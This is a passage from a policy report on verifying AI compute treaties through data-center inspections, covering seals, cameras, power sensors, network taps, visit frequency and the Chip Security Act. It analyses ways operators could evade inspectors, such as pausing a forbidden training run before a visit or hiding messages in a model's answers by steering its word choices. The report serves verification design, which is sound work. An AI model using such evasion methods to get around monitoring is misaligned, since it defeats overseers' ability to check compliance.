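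Records outside the building are more useful for dating a run. A supplier may have an invoice for extra drives, and a data vendor may have a contract for a large collection of text. Payroll and on-call schedules could show that a site declared for inference had engineers working overnight, possibly to watch a training run. These records don't prove that a run took place, and a company with permitted training could have innocent reasons for all of them. The staff interviews that Baker and colleagues propose could add to this evidence, since people who invent a story separately may contradict one another. Witnesses may also become more willing to talk after a change of government, as in Syria.

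### Learning from the model itself

Inspectors may also obtain a suspicious model, for instance from a whistleblower or a drive that someone forgot to erase. They can learn the number of weights from the file, but not how long the developer trained them. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 17 trillion tokens and 10²⁵ FLOP on 1.7 trillion, but the file is the same size in both cases. Inspectors could compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training they know, but better methods or data can raise scores without more computing.

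Testing a model on recent events can help date its training. If it can describe an event from March in detail, its training data must include text written after the event. This gives an earliest date only for the last stage of training, because the developer could have done the main run long before and added recent news during fine-tuning. A model that can't describe the event could still have been trained after it, since the developer may have left out recent text.

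Retraining the model from the declared data would not show where it came from either. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different, equally valid weights. It therefore tests whether a run looks like a genuine product of the declared procedure. The method relies on a plan posted by the developer before training and on snapshots saved during the run, so it would not help with a finished model without these records.

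Comparing weights can help inspectors trace one model to another. If separate runs end with different weights, a close numerical match between two large models is strong evidence that one derives from the other or that both come from the same parent. An operator could disguise the match by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the file but not its outputs, so inspectors would have to undo the reordering first. Further training would also weaken the match. Even a perfect match would not show which racks trained the model unless the chips had stored accurate snapshots of their weights during the run, as Shavit proposes.

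### Work in progress

Inspectors can check more while a job is running. They can see which racks are busy, ask which job is on them, and connect their own meter to the power cables. The program tested by Kimpson and colleagues could usually detect the rhythm of an undisguised run in the power draw within five minutes. But when their simulated sites mixed several jobs, the main job took 90 percent of the peak power used for AI work. A hidden run on 140 of the example site's 1,400 racks would take about a tenth of that power, and permitted runs elsewhere on the site would add their own rhythms. Separate meters for each hall would help, since 140 racks are 40 percent of a hall.

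Even a clear rhythm shows only that training is probably taking place, which may be legal. To find out whether a running job is the declared one, inspectors could ask the operator to save a checkpoint at a moment they choose, while they watch. They would keep the file's cryptographic fingerprint, so that the two sides could later check the file by rerunning the training steps that led to it.

However, the operator's software would write the checkpoint, and could write one from another job. Inspectors who saw a file appear on a screen would not know what was in the chips' memory. Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor next to each accelerator to save snapshots of the accelerator's memory or compare them with the declared work. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and could be fitted to existing chips, but inspectors can't add such a device to 100,800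 accelerators during a visit.

### Pausing the run

An operator with a forbidden training run in progress would probably hide it from inspectors, and could do so before they had finished signing in at the gate. It could save a last checkpoint, stop the job, and load an ordinary model onto the same racks to answer customers' questions. Sending a 6 TB checkpoint off-site over an 800-gigabit link takes one minute, after which the operator can delete the local copy. Restarting a job across 100,000 GPUs can take about ten minutes, and a job on 10,080 accelerators should not take much longer.

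The pause also delays training only slightly. A three-day visit adds about 2 percent to a run of four and a half months. When the inspectors leave, the operator copies the checkpoint back and continues from the same step.

Every observation during the visit would be accurate. The racks would be answering questions, the power curve would show no pattern typical of training, and the chips' memory would contain a permitted model. Inspectors could ask why the service on 140 racks had started only that morning, but the start time would come from the operator's own clocks and logs. Utility records might show a brief drop in power during the switch, unless the operator filled the gap with dummy calculations. Shorter notice and random timing would make the switch harder to arrange, but half an hour might be enough for a well-prepared operator.

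A visit is much more informative if inspectors already have records that the operator can't change. In the system Cankaya proposes, network taps would send inspectors fingerprints of the work as it ran, and each record would identify a single pass through a model, the hardware that did it and the time. An operator that paused a forbidden training run for the visit would still have to explain the previous week's traffic. Cankaya wants this much detail because totals, such as the share of computing used for training, aren't enough to check whether an operator is following more detailed rules.

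The table compares what inspectors can learn from a visit alone with what they could learn if the operator had already given them fingerprints of its records (hash commitments) or a third party had kept copies. The ratings are rough judgments that assume a capable state is trying to cheat.

| Question | Evidence on the day | Evidence if records were fixed earlier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips here? | Rack count, opened servers, signed responses from disconnected chips | Serial numbers and public keys from the baseline visit | High for a 1 percent shortfall, low for a few servers unless every chip responds |
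| Does this building contain undeclared chips? | Search of every room, power and cooling readings | Verified floor plan, earlier meter readings | High for a group of racks, moderate for scattered servers |
| Is a large training run in progress? | Rhythm in the power draw, the operator's job list | Power readings from before the visit | Fairly high if the run fills a hall and continues, low if the operator has paused it |
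| Is a running job the declared one? | A checkpoint saved while inspectors watch | Fingerprints of the settings, data and earlier checkpoints, with sample reruns | Low on the day, moderate with records |
| Did the site carry out a forbidden run last month? | Leftover files, counters, interviews | Fingerprints of job records, utility records, sample reruns | Low on the day, moderate with records |
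| How much computing did past jobs use? | Counters that nobody has reset | Chip-hour accounts, traffic readings sent in regularly | Low on the day, moderate with records |
| Did these chips train a forbidden model a year ago? | Almost none, unless staff talk or inspectors find the model and its training files | Weight snapshots stored by the chips | Very low on the day, high only if the snapshots are trustworthy |
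| Is there a hidden data center elsewhere? | None, apart from hints in shipping records and interviews | A chip registry that starts at the factory | Very low on the day, moderate with a complete registry |

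## Seals, cameras and sensors left between visits

A count holds only for the day of the visit. An operator could truck 140 racks to another building after one inspection and bring them back before the next. Inspectors can guard against this by leaving seals, cameras and sensors that show whether anything has changed. Nuclear inspectors call this aim "continuity of knowledge", and Georgia Tech cites North Korea as an example of losing it. After the country expelled inspectors in 2009, outsiders had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

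### How a seal works

A seal shows whether someone has opened the thing it closes, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The IAEA describes the problem as how an inspector can close a container, return three years later and know whether anyone has opened it. A tag only identifies an item. The simplest tag is a serial number or bar code, according to NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*.

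Engber (2005) described two basic kinds of seal used in nuclear inspections. An inspector can close a room for a day by wrapping the door handles with an adhesive strip. For longer periods, the usual seal was a pair of metal disks the size of a US quarter, attached to a thin wire that runs through a handle. Inspectors record each seal's unique marking before using it. When they return, they cut the wire, fit a new seal and take the old one to Vienna, where staff open it and check that it is the same one. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the materials cost perhaps a dollar, but that examining the returned seals takes about two staff, and that judging whether a seal was tampered with is fairly subjective.

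Inspectors can check the IAEA's newer seals on the spot, using a device that photographs the pattern etched on the seal and compares it with pictures from the day of installation. Electronic seals send light through a loop of fiber and record the time whenever someone opens the loop. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the latest model is in use at eight facilities in four states. Someone might still repair a broken seal or copy it, so engineers at the US Sandia National Laboratories have built a prototype from a material that "bruises" when anyone tampers with it, according to DSIAC, a US defense information center.

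In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras around the world.

### What to seal in a data center

Seals suit things that nobody should need to open. At the example site, inspectors could seal covers over empty rack positions, the lids of cable trays between halls, the doors of disused rooms, and spare circuit breakers that could power extra racks. If the operator kept 30 of the 210 spare servers in the storeroom for daily repairs, inspectors could seal the other 180, which contain 720 accelerators, in crates and then check only the crates.

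A seal protects only the opening it closes, so inspectors also have to look for other ways in, such as a loose back panel. Sealing a server also doesn't verify its contents. If inspectors opened 298 servers at the baseline visit and then sealed all 25,200, an empty case among the unopened servers would go undetected. The best time to seal a rack is during installation, when inspectors can check every accelerator before the rack starts work.

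Racks in use are harder to seal because technicians keep opening them. Earlier estimates were that 3 to 20 servers a day would leave for repair. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* derives a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from Meta's Llama 3 training, which would mean about 48 failures a day at the example site. The table shows how many racks would still have an intact seal after 90 days if these failures occurred at random and each required opening one rack.

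| Racks opened per day | Openings in 90 days | Racks with an intact seal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 | about 1,150 (82%) |
| 20 | 1,800 | about 390 (28%) |
| 48 | 4,320 | about 60 (5%) |

Sealing each server separately would work better. A wire through the server's release handles and the rack frame would show whether anyone had slid the server out, and repairing one server would leave the other 17 in the rack sealed. At 20 repairs a day, 7 percent of the seals would be broken after 90 days. However, the site would need 25,200 seals, almost as many as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023.

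Inspectors can read a seal without stopping a job. At a minute per seal, one person could check a random sample of 298 in five hours. If a strict agreement required checks on 19,600 servers, reading the seals would take ten inspectors about 33 hours, which is tedious but possible. Opening that many servers would stop the site's work for much of the visit.

A broken seal shows that someone opened something, but not why. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* examines the role of seals in the controversy over Iran's nuclear program, up to Iran's referral to the UN Security Council in early 2006, and treats their meaning as a matter of interpretation. At a data center where staff break several seals a day, the agreement would need a routine rule. For example, it could require every broken seal to match a repair ticket and every replacement server to prove its identity with its own key.

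### Cameras, doors and gates

Cameras can monitor places that seals can't, especially exits. Operators would probably object to cameras in the aisles, where they could film circuit boards, but a camera at a hall door needs to record only people, carts and crates. In the 90-day example used for the count, the footage should show 270 servers leaving for repair and 228 coming back. Door sensors that record each opening would help inspectors find the relevant footage.

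The IAEA's cameras have long-lasting batteries and sit in housings that reveal tampering. They encrypt their data and either send it to the agency or keep it for inspectors to review on site. A data center operator might prefer to keep the data on site, but inspectors would then learn about a missing rack only at the next visit.

Twenty cameras each taking a picture every two seconds would produce about 78 million pictures in 90 days, far too many for people to look through. The agency has a similar problem and now uses image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada, which has greatly reduced the time inspectors spend reviewing images. It also uses laser curtains, which detect anyone who enters a defined area, so inspectors don't have to seal every container inside. By the end of 2024, laser curtains were in use at five facilities in four states. At the example site, a curtain could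 guard the storeroom, or the fifth hall while it stands empty.

Cameras will sometimes fail, though the IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time. It also reports that they helped maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine when inspectors had trouble reaching facilities. If the cameras in one hall of the example site failed, inspectors could recount only that hall. If the operator had emptied 252 of the hall's 6,300 servers, inspectors who opened 75 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one emptied server.

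Even when the cameras work, a technician could remove accelerators from servers inside a hall and carry them out in a bag, or leave with a finished model on a pocket-sized drive. Preventing this would take bag searches and metal detectors at the doors, which employees may resent.

### Sensors on the power cables

To compare the power drawn by each rack with the power entering the hall, inspectors need meters that stay in place. A simple choice is a current transformer, a ring that fits around a cable. The current in the cable induces a much smaller current in the ring's winding, which inspectors can measure. The ring contains no chip or software, so either side can take one apart and see how it works.

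The example site would need about 1,404 rings, one for each rack and one for each hall's supply. At two readings a second each, they would produce roughly a gigabyte of data a day. The IAEA is testing its own electric current monitor that can run unattended.

An operator could evade a ring by running a second cable outside it, so inspectors could seal the cable trays on both sides and check the ring's readings against a portable meter at each visit. The operator may not want a rival to see how busy its chips are. A box on site could compare the readings and send out only an alarm, for instance when a hall draws 0.5 MW more than its declared racks, enough for about four extra racks. Cankaya suggests the same restriction for sensors that would detect hidden radio or sound signals from the servers.

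### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic in a cable without interrupting it. The simplest tap for optical fiber is a splitter, in which two fused glass fibers divide the light. Most of the light continues to its destination, while perhaps 5 or 10 percent goes to the inspectors' equipment.

Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the links between a site and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the site costs. In the estimate, a group of 256 GPUs produces 385,000 tokens a second. Chatbots often send each token inside about 250 bytes of formatting, so the group sends out roughly 0.77 gigabits a second (Gb/s), and a site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gb/s. With capacity for 100 times that traffic, the hardware would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data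 center. The $885,000 covers materials but not engineering work or the guards who would watch every other way out of the building.

Traffic inside a site is harder to tap, partly because there is far more of it. The links that join one group of 256 GPUs to others can carry about 205,000 Gb/s, some 270,000 times what the group sends to customers, which is too much to store in full. Tapping a link with a splitter also diverts some of its light, and the links have little to spare. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta showing that many links already receive weak signals, and expects that even a splitter diverting 10 percent of the light would measurably raise the failure rate.

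The fastest links are copper, which a splitter can't divide. Tapping them would require modifying the switch chips or inserting a device that reads and regenerates the signal. Either option needs a manufacturer's cooperation and would take at least a year to reach production. At the example site, the 72 accelerators in each rack communicate over copper, so taps between racks would miss a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which one rack could complete alone in six months. Some of Google's groups contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that a leading model's whole training run could finish inside one such group without crossing a tap.

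Cankaya proposes randomly sampling traffic on the optical links between groups. Every link would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording even 0.01 percent of the traffic would be useful, because the operator couldn't predict which moments inspectors would capture, and each large block of numbers practically identifies the calculation that produced it. These taps would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to the site's cost, depending on how deep in the network they sit. Taps on storage links, which would reveal when a job loads data or saves a checkpoint, would add another 0.3 to 0.5 percent, though a more detailed calculation in Cankaya's appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75 percent.

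### Fingerprints for the inspectors, data for the operator

A tap that sent customers' messages to a rival state would be unacceptable. In the system that Cankaya proposes, inspectors therefore hold only fingerprints of the traffic, the hash commitments described earlier, and the operator keeps the data:

1. A tap on every link out of the monitored area computes a fingerprint of each batch of traffic and sends only the fingerprints to inspectors.
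2. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The operator stores the traffic, with a list showing which fingerprints belong to which job.
4. Later, inspectors choose some fingerprints at random and send their choice over a one-way link to an isolated room inside the data center.
5. The operator supplies the matching data to the room, which holds the three small clusters described earlier. They check the data against the fingerprints, rerun the work and test it against the agreement's rules.
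6. The room releases a short verdict, which both sides see.

As with the chip count, about 3,000 random checks would probably reveal a false share of 0.1 percent, however much traffic there is. But the operator would have a lot to store, since at Cankaya's rates the example site would send out about 300 Gb/s, or 3,300 terabytes a day. Most of that is repetitive formatting, which compresses well.

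The table shows which parts of this arrangement inspectors would watch all the time.

| What inspectors monitor | How |
|---|---|
| People entering and leaving, and the equipment they touch | Continuously |
| The outer perimeter, and the cables of taps and sensors | Continuously |
| Radio and sound signals from the servers | Continuously, with only an alarm leaving the site |
| Traffic between the site and the outside world | Continuously, as fingerprints |
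| Traffic between groups of racks | By random sample |
| The data behind the fingerprints | By random sample, in the isolated room |
| Seals, splitters and the sensors themselves | By random sample, during inspections |

Taps at the edge of a site are meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving unnoticed, not to prevent the work itself. The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide messages in a model's answers. A model usually chooses each word partly at random, and the operator could steer those choices to encode a message. A rerun would catch most of this, but not changes small enough to pass for rounding differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could get through. If every accelerator at the example site produced 2,000 tokens a second and the operator controlled all the answers,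 about 20 megabits a second could leak, enough to carry out a 2-terabyte model in about nine days. Reruns without rounding differences could close most of this gap.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

The operator worries that inspectors might use a tap or camera to spy, while inspectors worry that the operator might tamper with their equipment in the months between visits. Cankaya advises against waiting for a chip that both sides trust, which would be one answer to these worries. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build shared electronics for checking nuclear weapons, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

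In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only the processors it supplies, and the two check each other. Both sides have to trust the splitters and similar components, which contain no logic. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, since it is only two pieces of glass in contact, or take a randomly chosen one to a laboratory.

Comparing fingerprints would not reveal a message hidden in the exact timing or color of the tap's light signals. The operator would therefore pass the signals through its own relay, which converts them to electrical signals and re-sends them as light at regular intervals. Inspectors could use a second splitter to check that the relay had not changed the fingerprints. Traffic to the outside world needs similar cleaning, because someone could hide messages in the header fields of data packets. The proposed gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers.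 Both sides contribute to each number and commit to their part before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result.

Powering the taps and the room is an unsolved problem because they need electricity from the building they monitor, and a power cable can carry hidden signals.

Cankaya doesn't expect seals and similar devices to stop a highly capable state on their own, partly because the state could secretly practice its attacks on a replica. Cankaya's design therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or even guards from several countries surround the equipment. An attacker would then have to defeat every layer at once without making a single mistake that inspectors notice.

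### What exists so far

Much of the hardware is already on the market. The stock exchange in Frankfurt uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp its trading traffic, partly so that regulators can check the records later. Nuclear researchers have built instruments that analyze a warhead's radiation measurements inside a closed system and show inspectors only a pass or a fail, which is a precedent for the isolated room.

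Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial switch to remove hidden messages from network traffic, and it handled 100 Gb/s links. Its design assumes, however, that one side can trust it. The gateway meant for two rivals exists only as a design and a software simulation, which ran at about 39 Mb/s, nearly 8,000 times too slow for the example site. Its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. As an independent check on the taps, Cankaya would like an outside probe to tell from response times whether data sits in one server's memory or its neighbor's, but nobody has yet shown that a probe can do this.

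## How often to visit, and with how much warning

Even with seals and cameras in place, inspectors have to decide how often to return and how much warning to give. Both choices depend on how long the evidence of a violation lasts. Fourteen undeclared racks in an annex stay there until the operator moves them, so any thorough visit before then can find them. A forbidden training run leaves almost no evidence once it ends, so a visit can usually catch it only while it is running.

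### Violations that last

The chance of detecting a lasting violation depends more on the total number of checks in a year than on how inspectors divide them among visits. If the operator has removed 3,800 of the example site's accelerators, a single visit with 80 random checks has a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. Four visits with 20 random checks each have the same combined chance, and the first visit alone has a 54 percent chance.

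More frequent visits mainly help inspectors discover missing chips sooner. The IAEA aims to detect the removal of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. For chips, the equivalent deadline is the time the missing accelerators would need to finish a forbidden run. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, as in the chip-hour accounts, 3,800 accelerators would need about ten months and 15,200 would need about two and a half.

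Inspectors who visit on predictable dates would also miss racks that the operator moves out after one inspection and returns before the next. If 140 racks were away for 88 days between two quarterly visits, they could complete about three quarters of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors instead made four visits a year at random times, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one visit fell while the racks were away.

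### The chance of visiting during a run

Suppose inspectors visit at random moments, λ times a year on average, and a forbidden run lasts T years. The average number of visits during the run is then λT, and the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

The term e^(−λT) is the chance that no visit falls within the run. With 12 visits a year and a 90-day run, λT is 12 × 90/365, or about 3, so the chance of a visit during the run is about 95 percent. The whole example site could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 11.5 days, and at 12 visits a year the chance of a visit during that run is only 31 percent.

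| Average visits a year | 11.5-day run | 30-day run | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| 4 | 12% | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 31% | 63% | 95% |
| 52 | 81% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 95 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognize the run when they arrive. If they recognize it only half the time, the effective λ is halved, and the site would need 190 visits a year for a 95 percent chance of catching the 11.5-day run.

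Smaller sites need fewer visits because they take longer to finish a given run. For a 95 percent chance of at least one visit during a run of length T, the visit rate λ has to be about 3/T. A site with 10,000 of the same accelerators needs almost four months for 10²⁶ FLOP, so nine or ten visits a year are enough. This works out to roughly one visit a year for every thousand accelerators.

The training threshold matters just as much. At the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in their draft treaty, the example site could finish a forbidden run in under three hours. Inspectors would have to visit 26 times a day for a 95 percent chance of being there during the run. No schedule of visits can enforce a limit that low at a site this large. Faster chips also increase the number of visits needed at any limit. With accelerators four times as fast, the site could finish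 a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days and would need some 380 visits a year.

### Quotas and random timing

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, 10 at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and 8 at sites that held only non-deployed ones. With a quota, the host knows that inspectors won't come every week, but it also knows when the quota has run out. Once one side had used all 18 inspections, the other knew that no routine inspection would follow until the next treaty year.

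A promise of exactly one visit a month has the same fault. If inspectors come on the 3rd, the operator knows they won't return that month. If the day were chosen at random, the visit would leave at least 11.5 clear days after it in about 62 percent of months.

Inspectors can keep visits unpredictable by drawing lots every morning, with a 1 in 30 chance of a visit that day. The operator then can't use the date of the last visit to predict the next, because the chance is the same every day. The number of visits would vary, usually between 6 and 19 a year, so the agreement would have to set an average rather than a maximum. A host that feared harassment could ask inspectors to draw the dates in advance and lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. At the end of the year, the host could check that inspectors hadn't chosen dates to coincide with, say, a product launch.

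The hour of each visit should be random too. If inspectors came only during a 40-hour working week, the operator could train at night and on weekends, which make up 76 percent of the week. The 11.5-day run would then take about 15 days, with no risk of inspectors arriving while it was running. Large data centers have staff on duty around the clock, so a visit at 3 a.m. would be unwelcome but possible.

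When one body inspects many sites, it also has to choose among them. If it spread 18 visits a year over 100 equal sites, each would have a 4 percent chance of a visit during a 90-day run. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of about 2.3 per facility. At that rate, a data center would have a 43 percent chance of a visit during a 90-day run and a 7 percent chance during an 11.5-day run. Inspectors would do better to visit sites with many accelerators and fast links between racks more often, while leaving every site some chance of a visit.

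### How much notice

Random timing is useful only if the operator can't hide a violation between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. The table gives rough estimates for the example site, assuming the operator has five crews and each crew needs four hours to drain, disconnect and crate one rack.

| What the operator wants to hide | Time it needs | Longest notice that would still work |
|---|---|---|
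| A running training job | 10 to 30 minutes | Almost none |
| Ten undeclared servers | An hour or two | Under an hour |
| 14 undeclared racks | About 11 hours | A few hours |
| 140 undeclared racks | Nearly five days | A day or two |

Treaty inspections have come with hours or days of notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives commercial plants two to five days, depending on the chemicals they handle. Under New START, the inspecting country announced an inspection at least 32 hours before its team landed, but named the base only after the landing. The host then had an hour to stop moving weapons at that base.

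Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state gets a week's notice of most routine inspections, and 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. The agency can make some inspections without notice. A later protocol lets inspectors already at a nuclear site ask to see any building there with two hours' notice. At some enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of an unannounced request, which leaves little time to undo changes to the pipework.

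Two hours' notice would be short enough to catch undeclared racks, but an operator could still stop or change a training job in that time. A ban on moving equipment after an inspection is announced, like the one in New START, helps with hardware. If cameras record the doors of each hall, inspectors can check the footage for anything that left after the announcement, so even a day's notice would do little to help an operator hide hardware. An agreement could also forbid the operator to change jobs after the announcement, but inspectors could confirm that the operator had complied only if a meter or network tap was already in place.

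Travel adds to the warning. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored group of chips within 12 hours of an international airport. Twelve hours would be long enough to clear out 14 racks if the operator knew where the team was going. Visa applications and hotel bookings could give the visit away even earlier. Inspectors could avoid much of this warning by living in the host country with standing permission to travel, and by naming the site only when they reach its gate.

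Frequent visits can't make up for long notice. If the operator of the example site has enough notice to pause its forbidden run for every visit, inspectors will never see it. Even 95 one-day visits a year would stop the run for only about a quarter of the time, so it would take 15 or 16 days instead of 11.5.

The IAEA has a partial remedy at some fuel factories. The operator records its receipts and shipments in a secure electronic "mailbox" before it knows whether inspectors are coming, and keeps the material on hand for an agreed period. Inspectors then arrive at random and check the entries. A data center operator could likewise submit an hourly list of which job was running on which racks. An operator that had falsely listed a job as inference could still switch to real inference when inspectors reached the gate, but it would need to have a matching substitute ready for every rack and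 every hour.

### Inspectors who stay

The surest way to inspect without warning is to keep inspectors on site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how the inspectors watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by the company Hercules.

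According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty let these inspectors weigh vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile at the edge of the factories, and in some cases x-ray them, but not go inside. This worked because a missile is too big to leave any other way. Inspectors at a data center's gate could stop a truck full of racks, but they could miss single accelerators and would not see a forbidden run, which does not pass through the gate.

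Resident inspectors would therefore have to work inside the building to catch training. One of them could make an unannounced check of the halls and their power meters once a day. Even if each check had only a one in four chance of exposing an 11.5-day run, 11 checks would have a 96 percent chance. Staffing a post around the clock takes about five people, so one post in each of the example site's four halls and one at each of two gates would take about thirty people, as many as the Americans had at Votkinsk.

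Scher and colleagues point to two American examples of inspectors who work inside private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. But these officials enforce their own country's law, and a foreign rival's inspectors would learn far more of what a company wants to protect. Resident inspectors may also become friendly with staff or predictable in their rounds, so a treaty body would want to rotate them.

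### Visits, residents or instruments

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for continuous on-site verification of how operators use their chips at every declared site. The methods could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If these methods can't show that the chips are free of forbidden work, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors or instruments keep checking that they stay off. A switched-off hall is much easier to verify than a busy one, since a forbidden run would raise its power draw by megawatts.

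They would start with on-site inspectors because they consider remote monitoring technology too insecure. They cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible within months. Once chips could reliably report their own use, inspectors would not need to visit as often.

The draft would also let the treaty's technical body tell a state to move its chips into fewer buildings if they were spread across too many to monitor. This would not reduce the number of random visits, because the rule is one a year for every thousand accelerators. Ten sites of 10,000 accelerators need about 95 visits a year in total, and so does one site of 100,000. But 95 visits to a single site can justify a permanent office there, while ten scattered sites would each get a visit every five or six weeks.

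Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar preference for continuous monitoring by a different method. They used an Uppsala University database that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, 95 percent of inspectors came from the states themselves. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times as often as two-state treaties did. Institutions also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

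Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that all ten clauses forbidding states to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of surveillance were in treaties between two states, as were all seven bans on concealment. They think an AI treaty with many members should include similar protection, although it would be the first multilateral treaty to do so.

One proposed new organization would rely mainly on a global monitoring network, with visits as a backup. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites, and would visit others when the data looked unusual or a member state asked. Unusual data would trigger some inspections automatically, because states often hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

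The counts show what negotiators chose, but they don't measure how well those choices worked. Institutions may rely on remote monitoring partly because they monitor activities that can be detected from a distance. Seismometers can record underground nuclear tests from other countries, but a training run gives off no comparable signal. Hourly grid records would miss a run on 140 racks at the example site, and an operator that wanted to cheat would not volunteer honest readings. Remote monitoring of data centers therefore seems better suited to choosing which sites to visit than to clearing the ones it doesn't flag.

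Still, a system that depends only on visits is fragile. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty stayed in force until February 2026. If monitoring equipment had been installed at the sites, it could have kept recording.

The right mix of visits, resident inspectors and instruments depends on the compute threshold and the size of the site. At a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, random visits at very short notice could be enough for a site of 10,000 accelerators, if inspectors can also recognize a training run. The example site would need resident inspectors, or instruments that visiting inspectors check. At 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly every large site would need continuous monitoring, so the draft treaty's strict limit largely explains why its inspection requirements are so heavy.

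### "Periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to a rule on routine visits is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips. It would cover only exported chips, and the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for each one. One version, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location as one such mechanism. Others are regular statements from a trusted company that it can account for all the chips, and signals that prove a chip's location. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so it might never require an audit.

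The audits were added later. An early text published by the House Select Committee on China defined the mechanism only in general terms, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, objects that the word "periodic" does not require random dates or short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman also criticizes the deadlines, because the department would have a year to require the mechanisms, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version, and improved mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years.

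The objection to "periodic" is strongest for chips that an owner lends out between audits. It is weaker for smuggling, because chips sold to a buyer in China usually don't come back, so an audit on any date could find them missing. But warning also gives smugglers time to set up dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case. The word "periodic" does not rule out surprise audits, so the department could require random dates when it writes the detailed rules. Huizenga's text separately lets the department verify the ownership and location of exported chips in any manner it considers appropriate, although an American official would still need the host country's consent to enter a building there.

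The Chip Security Act does not seem to provide for many government inspectors. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need ten more employees to write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Exporters would presumably have to arrange most of the audits themselves.

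Industry has mainly objected to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

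The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it along with two other bills on chip exports. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that the text of the defense package could appear within days. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. As of December 5, Congress had not voted on the final package. If it becomes law that month with the one-year deadline intact,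 the department will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms.

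## When the findings do not match the declaration

When inspectors find a discrepancy between the declaration and the site, they have to work out whether it was a mistake or a deception. US export controls have produced two examples. In both, American officials and company staff visited buildings that were supposed to hold Nvidia chips, and outside evidence revealed more than the visits did.

### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

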